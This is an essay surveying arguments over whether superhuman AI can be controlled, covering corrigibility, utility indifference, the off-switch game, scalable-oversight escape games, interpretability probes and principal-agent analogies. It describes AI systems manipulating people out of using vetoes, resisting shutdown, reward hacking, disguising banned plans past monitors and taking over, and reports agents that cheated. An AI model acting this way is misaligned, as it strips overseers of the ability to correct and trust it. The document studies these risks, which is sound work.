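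The executive's problem would remain even if every employee wanted what was best for her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same of AI. A system that cares about human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still have a reason to make people less likely to use their veto, which it can do without hurting anyone. For example, it might present every choice in a way that leads people to agree. In the extreme case, people would still have a veto but could never use it in practice. The argument assumes that the system doesn't expect overrides to help correct its mistakes. A system that took a veto as evidence of its own mistake would have a reason to preserve people's ability to use it.

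Aguirre also argues that control puts people in a contest with an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) sets out a simple version of such a contest in an economic model of a "jungle", where the strong can take what the weak have. The owner of an AI loses everything by switching it on if three conditions hold. The AI's interests differ from the owner's, it is stronger than the owner, and it wants a great deal. This last condition is

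*x* > *H*(*s*),

where *x* is the amount of resources that would suit the AI best, *s* is the owner's strength, and *H*(*s*) is everything held by agents no stronger than the owner. If those agents have 100 units between them and the AI's ideal amount is 150, the owner ends up with nothing. If its ideal amount is 60, total loss no longer follows. The model makes clear how much depends on what the system wants, and a jungle has no police.

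Speaking to NDTV in November 2026, Russell asked, "How do you retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings?" and said a positive answer seems extraordinarily difficult to find. He was responding to a question about losing control, a phrase that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had used in a recent warning. Wang was more hopeful. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he strongly believes that people can gain agency from the technology, though probably only if the whole industry changes course.

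Russell's question is hard partly because of the word "forever". If the chance of losing control is 1% a year, the chance of losing it within a century is about 63%. But if the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every year as people learned, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether methods of control improve faster than the AI systems do.

The phrase "more powerful" is also ambiguous. It could mean "able to win any contest with people", in which case people lose by definition, or "more intelligent", in which case the outcome depends on how readily intelligence turns into power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a more intelligent system is better at searching among the actions available to it, but needs control over the world to gain new ones. It also has to wait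 for the results of experiments, which reasoning cannot always replace. Even a system that could manipulate people into consenting would still have to get past institutions and technical barriers to control, say, a power grid. On this view, governments should worry less about how intelligent a system is and more about what it is connected to.

This seems to me the right place to challenge Aguirre's argument, but the reply has a gap, which the paper acknowledges. Its safeguards cannot stop a system that gets around them before anyone responds and uses its new control immediately. In digital settings, tests and takeovers can both be quick, so the whole process might be short. Developers are also connecting AI systems to more of the world because that makes them useful.

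The problem of speed is easier to address, because people can set limits in advance. The slow executive could give each employee a company card with a spending limit that applies even while she sleeps. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically after a steep fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that effective control does not require approving every action, since limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide much of that control. It adds that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without that system. Limits set in advance also have to cover events that nobody has thought of, which is the problem of requisite variety again.

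Some researchers treat two of Aguirre's five requirements, override and shutdown, as ordinary design goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point. It advises developers to put these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that engineers can build such mechanisms for a superintelligence.

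A superintelligence that accepted such limits would be accepting constraints it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers how that could happen. The system might value the constraints, but that requires solving the alignment problem first. Its architecture might make escape impossible at any level of intelligence, but nobody has demonstrated this. Or the system might be too weak to escape, in which case it isn't the kind of system people are worried about. The paper also allows that a capable system might reason its way to accepting correction because human trust is useful to it, but such a system may stop behaving well once that changes.

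Aguirre's claim that superintelligence would be uncontrollable applies mainly to the path that developers are on now. He allows that they might be able to build a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems, taking extreme care and expanding the systems' abilities gradually, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. *Control Inversion* recommends no policy, but Aguirre had already recommended one in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay on why and how to "close the gates" to superintelligence.

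### Why today's methods might fail

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. This claim allows that the problem may have a solution. In remarks that Yampolskiy collects, Yudkowsky says that when he calls something impossible, he means that he can't see a way to do it, not that he has a proof. He also says he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing.

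Training shapes an AI's goals only indirectly, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very different goals could produce the same good conduct in training but different conduct elsewhere. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so gave people a taste for sweetness. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste with almost no calories, which defeats the purpose it evolved to serve. A superintelligence might similarly satisfy the drives left by its training in ways that have no place for people. They argue that its makers could not learn from the mistake, because they would lose the ensuing conflict.

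The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that much of this makes sense only if machines are going to become conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how the reader defines the word. The essay replies that the answer affects what one should predict. The objection has some merit, since Stockfish plays ruthlessly on the board but never tries to stop anyone from unplugging it. However, the prediction depends on how far a system's goal-directed behaviour extends beyond its task, which people can study without deciding whether the system is conscious.

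A more damaging objection is that developers can do things that evolution could not. Evolution worked only through survival and reproduction, whereas developers can, if imperfectly, give a system examples of good conduct, look at its internal workings, and test it in invented situations and correct it before release. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers correct only the faults they notice, and that the most important test is unavailable, because the only way to find out for certain whether a system would seize power is to give it the chance. I think this reply makes their conclusion a serious possibility. It falls well short of showing that everyone would die, because it doesn't establish that the faults developers miss would usually be fatal.

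### Christiano's warning about training

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has a similar worry. He helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, speaking only for himself, and he and Wiblin published the text with an introduction.

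As Rob Wiblin summarises the argument, training produces models that pursue high scores, and these models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task. It solves the problem honestly in 20, cheats crudely in 30, cheats subtly in 10, and fails in 40. If the automatic check catches no cheating, training reinforces 60 attempts, and one in six of those is a subtle cheat. If the developers then add a monitor that catches every crude cheat but no subtle ones, training reinforces only 30 attempts, and one in three is a subtle cheat. The developers see cheating fall to zero, even though the share of subtle cheats among the reinforced attempts has doubled.

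The share of honest work has also doubled, from a third to two thirds, so the monitor was still worth adding. The outcome depends on how often the model can succeed honestly and how much subtle cheating the monitor misses. If a task is too hard for the model to solve, every rewarded attempt would be undetected cheating. Training also differs from punishing people, because a fine gives a dishonest driver a reason to behave but leaves her character much as it was, while training changes the model's dispositions and can make it either more honest or better at hiding its cheating.

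Cheating on a test is still far from taking over the world, which would require agents to see humans as obstacles to overcome and to want complete control. On Wiblin's account, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Christiano's leading example, did neither. A skeptic can therefore accept the argument's claims about cheating and still ask where the ambition to take over would come from. One answer is that a system that aims for a high score has some reason to control whatever sets the score. But this is the instrumental convergence thesis again, and Thorstad's objection applies, since having a reason to seek power is much weaker than seeking it regardless of the consequences. Christiano describes the available fixes as "promising but partial", which leaves open how much of the problem they can solve.

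### What his odds mean

Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He says there is a high risk of this within three years and some meaningful risk within six to 12 months.

His most quoted figure is a roughly even chance of a takeover if developers built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. He hopes the true figure is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. He still calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, but gives no number for that case. He also says there is no quantitative model or reference class to draw on, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

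Two months earlier he had given lower figures, a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. These don't contradict the coin flip, which assumes the fastest possible development and sets no time limit. He has also estimated how likely an AI is to become capable of taking over, whether or not it would try. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government existing within a year.

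The short dates assume that AI will soon speed up its own development. Infobae reports Christiano as saying that, in a set of freelance jobs that take people about 10 hours, AI systems did fewer than 2% acceptably a year ago and now manage around 40%. He also thinks that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. Experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide for machine learning.

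Outsiders can't easily check his reasoning, because much of the evidence belongs to the companies. He says that three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. Infobae also cites Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. I put more weight on his account of training, which other people can test, than on any of the percentages.

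Christiano does not think control is impossible. In an earlier remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that failing to solve the problem so far is not strong evidence that nobody can. He now wants developers to pause progress on the most advanced systems until security and alignment catch up. He worries that even this could go wrong, because someone might steal a very powerful system that a company had built and then held back.

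## The view that machines can be made more controllable than people

Other researchers are more hopeful about the methods that worry Christiano, because these methods give developers powers over a model that no government has over its citizens. Developers choose what a model learns from, and they can run it through the same situation thousands of times, copy it, record everything that happens inside it, and withdraw it from use.

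Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, add that an AI system has no inherent conflict of interest with its owner. A delivery driver has interests of her own, and her contract has to allow for them. With an AI system, they argue, conflict arises because designers cannot specify a reward that encourages the right behaviour in every situation. That would make control largely an engineering problem of finding and closing gaps in the reward. But a model can still pick up unwanted goals during training, before it is deployed.

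### Powers that no employer has

A company that wants to know whether a driver would take a bribe can test her only once or twice before she becomes suspicious, which is too few times to estimate how often she would accept. A developer can offer a model the same bribe 1,000 times, wiping its memory after each attempt, and then change the amount or the wording. If the model refuses every time, the developer can be about 95% confident that it would accept less than 0.3% of the time in that situation.

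But if the model handles a million such offers a day, at a rate of 0.3% it would still accept 3,000 bribes a day. The estimate also covers only situations like the test, and models sometimes recognise they are being tested.

A developer who fixes a fault in one model can give every user the corrected version, but any fault that remains is in every copy too. A trick that exploits that fault can work on all the copies, whereas one trick is unlikely to work on all 100 drivers at a depot, because their weaknesses differ. A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls every copy, so nobody can recall a model whose files are public or stolen.

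Developers might use these powers to build the kind of AI systems that Tallinn and Ngo want in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, which make decisions for people on request but have no lasting goals beyond the tasks people give them. Under their "principle of deference", designers should be wary of building a system that goes ahead when its user has explicitly told it not to. The system may still refuse an order, such as an illegal one. A deferential system would be less useful in some ways, since it would not stop its user from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo accept this drawback, and think people would still have to monitor the system continuously.

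### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, it repairs the measure or at least tells someone. It also preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

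Soares and colleagues point out that programmers can simply stop and modify present-day systems. The difficulty begins when a system is able to interfere. They study a simple case, a system with a shutdown button, and ask for a set of goals under which it would:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. have no incentive to press it or get someone else to press it;
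4. build only systems that also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its ordinary goals.

Soares and colleagues argue that a system penalised for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button would still have a reason to influence its programmers, so it would search for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a system that has no reason to search for such methods.

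Another approach is to reward the system for shutting down, but the reward has to be exactly right. Suppose the system expects 100 points from continuing its work. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by keeping people away from the off button. If shutting down is worth 150, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only until the value of its work changes.

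*Utility indifference* keeps adjusting the reward to prevent this. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from a guard who has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of trouble. A very intelligent system could respond by taking control of the guard or the explosives, so Armstrong asks how to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system scores *N* for its ordinary work if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it scores *S* + *f*, where *S* measures how well it shuts down and

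*f* = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if someone presses).

The system now expects the same score whether or not its button is pressed, so it won't give up any of its ordinary score to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues prove that this creates other problems. For example, a system writing software for construction machines would not accept even a tiny delay to make those machines stop when someone presses its button, because *f* would compensate it for their failure to stop.

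The system may also cause its own shutdown to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected score without a press is 10. Because *f* gives it the same expected score with a press, it builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A system that couldn't reach its button might do damage after every bad result to make people press the button.

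Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open". *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the system's goal. If such a system became able to escape human control, it would press its own shutdown button, which would also warn people of what it could do. The paper argues that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. But to get any work from the system, people would have to keep the button out of its reach until the work was done.

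These results concern systems that maximise a score their designers wrote down. Developers train today's language models on examples and feedback instead, and might be able to teach them a general habit of accepting correction without writing a formula for it. The proofs don't rule this out, but they show how easily a rule that looks safe can give a system a reason to misbehave.

### The off-switch game

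Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach, in which the system tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the system off. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth 0, and let *π*(*U*) be the probability that the person allows it. The system's incentive to wait is

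*Δ* = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over everything the system thinks possible. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off.

Suppose the system estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the action only when it was good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The system keeps its off switch because the overseer has information that the system lacks.

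Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Suppose also that the system is now more confident, and puts the chance that the action is good at 90%. Acting is now worth 7. Deferring is worth 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20, or 9 − 11*e*. Deferring is therefore better than acting only if *e* is below about 0.18.

| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is the best option while *e* is below |
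|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 0.18 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

At 60% confidence, the system will defer to an overseer who is wrong two times in five, but at 99% it won't defer to one who is wrong one time in 40. If it is certain, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, using a different model, that when the human is imperfectly rational, the system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

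An AI system can be right to ignore its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the system's confidence may be misplaced. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20, and not acting 0. The system is 90% sure its action is good when the true chance is 60%, and the overseer errs 20% of the time. The system calculates that acting is worth 7 and deferring 6.8, so it acts. In fact acting is worth −2 and deferring 3.2, so it should have deferred to the overseer.

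This incentive is likely to weaken as AI improves, because a more capable system will often be more confident in its own judgment and find more mistakes in ours. Designers can't solve this by making the system doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes a system less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that a system with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

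Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. If programmers told a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left it to find out what satisfies them, it might investigate which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its uncertainty about what satisfies people would not extend to the mistaken instruction itself. The principle of deference avoids some of these problems by having the system accept a "no" even when it believes the person is wrong. But this deference would have to be part of the system's motivation, and would not follow from its calculation of what is best for the person.

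### Supervising work that people cannot judge

An off switch is of little use if people can't tell when to press it. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, often with help from other AI systems.

One method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose the delivery company asks whether a 400-page contract contains a penalty for late parcels. One system says it doesn't, and the other points to clause 212. The manager then only has to read one clause instead of 400 pages. Researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. A dishonest debater can try to avoid exposure by making a long, obscure argument whose flaw nobody can find. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, some forms of debate still work against such arguments, according to the overview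 in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

*Weak-to-strong training* uses answers from a weaker model, the teacher, to train a stronger one, the student. The student may learn the task the teacher was attempting without copying all its mistakes. Researchers measure how much of the gap the student closes between the teacher's score and the score the student would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 90%, a student that reaches 75% has closed half the gap. The weak model stands in for people supervising a superintelligence, but those people would not know the right answers, as the researchers do.

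Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, with an overseer, the Guard, trying to stop an opponent, Houdini. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

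where *H* and *G* are Houdini's and the Guard's ratings at the game. A player rated 400 points lower should win about one game in 11. Each model also had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game.

They then calculated how often *nested* oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 general points between the first Guard and the final Houdini, using the best number of steps.

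| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. In one encouraging result, more capable judges did better on one set of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did, mostly because stronger models wrote more faults that worked. The stronger models were no better at hiding those faults.

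These figures are not forecasts for a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues used simple games, told the models to misbehave, and tested single contests, then calculated the results of the longer chains. A developer would have powers that the Guards lacked, such as rerunning Houdini, looking inside it or retraining it. But oversight would have to improve enormously to meet the standards of other dangerous technologies. The paper cites a US limit for nuclear reactors of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 years of operation.

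### What interpretability can and cannot show

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers specify "how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Researchers can now find some of the concepts a model is using and test what those concepts do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude with a tool called the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). It measures how patterns of activity inside the model affect what it later writes, averaged over many contexts. The lens identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, blog post, 2026). The model can use these concepts flexibly. Once "France"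 is active, for example, it can recall the capital or the currency.

No employer can read a driver's thoughts like this. But most of the model's processing happens outside this set of concepts, so the model could still contain a plan that doesn't appear there.

Lie detectors have a similar weakness. Researchers train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to recognise the internal activity that accompanies a model's false statements. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), probes are reasonably accurate but have trouble with sophisticated deception and with models trained to evade them. Even an accurate probe may raise mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose one statement in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe correctly classifies 95% of both lies and honest statements. Among a million statements, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 lies but also flag 49,950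 honest statements, so fewer than 2% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can produce false confidence. One common tool breaks a model's activity into simpler features, but it can find different features when researchers retrain it from another random starting point. Barez and colleagues doubt that current interpretability methods are enough to deal with the most serious failures, and recommend using them alongside tests of behaviour. Interpretability can provide evidence that a model is using a particular concept, but cannot yet establish that a model has no dangerous goal.

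### AI systems that do alignment research

If human researchers are too slow to solve these problems, AI systems might help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's first attempt at this, which was on weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in seven days, and nine copies of Claude recovered 97% in five days, according to the summary in *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*.

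In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten common faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code.

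The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If training raised a model's rate of good behaviour from 60% to 90%, the method closed 75% of the gap. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved behaviour on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. The agents beat the best human proposal on deception by only about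 20%.

The most relevant experiment for controlling a stronger system used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it trained (156 points against 158 on a general index of AI capabilities), while a superintelligence might be much further ahead of its supervisors.

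A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues say that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a monitor built on the same model might share their blind spots.

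Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which suits the evidence better because the agents worked only on faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods damaged abilities outside the few they checked.

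Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research cannot be scored reliably. People would have to judge the work, and they could approve work that is wrong. If automated researchers repeatedly made the same subtle mistake, people might rely on their work and release a dangerous system. Automation can therefore speed up the repair of known faults, but it still depends on scalable oversight for problems that people cannot check.

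### Behaviour and motive

Critics of this approach argue that training changes what a model does without revealing why it does it. A model may behave well because it has the goals its developers intended, or only because it learned other goals that earned the same rewards. Tallinn and Ngo call this the problem of *inner alignment*.

Bad behaviour is also weak evidence of motive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that if training, instructions or the surrounding software already explain why a model deceived someone, the deception is not independent evidence that the model has a deceptive goal of its own. For example, the Houdinis in the oversight games deceived the Guards because researchers had told them to.

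Developers can reply that they are better placed than any employer to investigate motives. If a model refuses a bribe, they can rerun the scenario with the chance of detection set at 50%, 1% and zero to test whether it refused only because it expected to be caught. If it starts accepting bribes as the risk falls, they have learned something about its reasons that an employer could hardly find out about an employee. They can also look for the concept of detection inside the model and suppress it to see whether the answer changes.

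These experiments are a real advantage, but they work only if the model doesn't detect that the scene is staged, and they cover only the situations that developers think to test. An employer doesn't know her drivers' motives either, but she can assume that they fall within the familiar human range and that the harm one driver can do is usually limited. Developers can't make those assumptions about a superintelligence.

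## The view that contracts, law and rights can govern AI systems

Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists think people can govern AI systems in much the same way as employers manage drivers. Employers don't know exactly what motivates their drivers, but they can write contracts, rely on courts to enforce them, and buy insurance in case that fails. On this view, an AI system doesn't have to share people's values, as long as it has good reasons to keep its agreements with them.

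### Whether smarter agents cost more

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how people might lose control of AI without a sudden takeover. Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try many strategies and keep the ones that work. It could learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but helping Bob work out whether he *should* is much harder, because trial and error can't show which answer is right. Christiano feared that as AI took over more work, society would get more of what it can measure at the expense of what it wants. He also feared that some systems would come to seek influence and game whatever standard people set for them. Eventually many automated systems might fail together, and people might be unable to recover.

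The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this is a principal-agent problem, and that he knows of nothing in the large literature on such problems that supports so extreme an outcome. He finds it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. For example, a delivery company might get work worth 100 from its drivers and lose 10 of that to agency problems, keeping 90. If AI systems did work worth 1,000 and losses grew in proportion, the company would lose 100 and keep 900. It would end up with less than the original 90 only if losses exceeded 910, or 91% of the value.

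Hanson lists several things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, noisy results, and agents who are unusual or can easily coordinate, but he does not include intelligence. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and their models still produce only modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king would do better by choosing less capable advisers. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

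He claims that smarter agents are no worse *all else equal*, but more capable AI would probably change other things too. People may find its work harder to follow, which means more hidden information, and copies of one system may coordinate more easily than strangers do. But copies are also easy to replace, and competition between agents tends to reduce rents. Theory alone can't settle which effect would be larger.

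Christiano answered that the standard models assume a perfectly rational king as well. He expects that a king with less ability than his advisers would suffer the same kind of losses as one with less information. He also pointed out that a king can be worse off when a neighbouring king gets better advisers, because he then has to leave more decisions to his own advisers to keep up. Hanson replied that some models do combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't produce huge extra rents.

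Stuart Armstrong looked at real child kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* Edward V of England's protector, Richard III, took his throne and probably his life. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists see few such cases because they study places where institutions punish the worst betrayals. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI systems, which is disputed.

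Armstrong's examples show that an agent can take everything, but not that clever agents do so more often. A commenter on his post noted that the useful comparison is between how often advisers deposed child rulers and how often they deposed adults. Another pointed out that the average may be the wrong measure, because a thousand AI agents could be harmless on average and still include one that causes a catastrophe.

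In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed what the principal-agent literature could contribute to this debate and concluded that it gave little support to either side. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out disastrous surprises. Most also assume that someone can enforce the contract. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The results also depend heavily on the details of each model, so a finding about managers and shareholders may not apply to AI.

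Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required extremely high rents. He said that it didn't, and that he expected ordinary rents to accumulate. An AI system that keeps a little of what it earns may do every job well and leave its owner richer. The harm comes later, if AI systems have gained enough wealth and influence to decide what happens. Principal-agent models don't cover what agents do with their savings. Hanson accepts that AI systems might eventually control most capital if the law let them own it, but he treats this as a separate and familiar concern.

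Carlier and Davidson think that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would soon notice and stop using them. That is plausible if a system cheats every month, but much less so if it keeps every agreement until it is strong enough to break one safely.

### Filling the gaps in a contract

Even an enforceable contract leaves most things unspecified. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares writing a contract with telling an AI system what to do. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Developers face the same task when they write a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation.

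In practice, nobody can write a contract that covers every situation or fully specify an AI system's goals. People drafting a contract fail to foresee some situations, and covering all the ones they do foresee would cost too much. They leave out terms a court couldn't verify, much as developers leave out goals they don't know how to build into a system. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

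Suppose the delivery company pays a driver a bonus of 5 for each parcel she delivers before noon. A fallen tree blocks the road to her last 12 customers. She can take a long detour and lose 60 in bonuses, or drive through someone's garden fence and arrive on time. Her contract doesn't mention fences, so by its wording alone, she would earn more by breaking the fence.

The driver takes the detour anyway. The owner of the fence could sue for the repair, which might cost 300, and a court might find that her contract includes an unwritten duty to drive with reasonable care. Her neighbours would also think badly of her. She probably never calculates any of this, because she already knows that delivery drivers don't drive through fences. But if an AI system's reward function counts only punctual parcels, breaking the fence adds 60 to its reward and subtracts nothing. The company could add a penalty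 for breaking fences, but it would then need penalties for damaging hedges and flower beds and for running over dogs.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that researchers should build AI systems that can do what the driver did, using law and culture to fill in the missing terms. Language models already have some of the knowledge this requires, because their training text contains a lot about fences and what people think of those who break them. But knowing the right answer is weak evidence of how a system would act, as with GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours.

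Economists have also studied agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A delivery company that can count parcels but can't observe careful driving may do better to offer weaker bonuses for speed, because strong ones would make its drivers careless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI developers who concentrate on the performance they can measure may likewise worsen the performance they can't, which is close to Christiano's concern about measurable goals.

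They are more tentative about systems that might actively resist correction. One suggestion is to look at how willing a system is to ask for human input. This works if a misaligned system loses more from human correction than an aligned one does. Suppose a system gains 5 by asking, but correction then loses an aligned system 1 and a misaligned one 10. Only the aligned system would ask. But if passing as aligned would gain the misaligned system another 20 later, it would gain 15 overall by asking, and people could no longer tell the two apart.

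Another suggestion is that people may have to "buy out" a system when they discover they gave it the wrong goal. A company that wants to change a contract often has to pay the other party to agree, and the old contract is the starting point for bargaining. An AI system might similarly need compensation for giving up its original reward. Utility indifference provides such compensation, but with the side effects that Soares and colleagues found.

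### Whom the system serves

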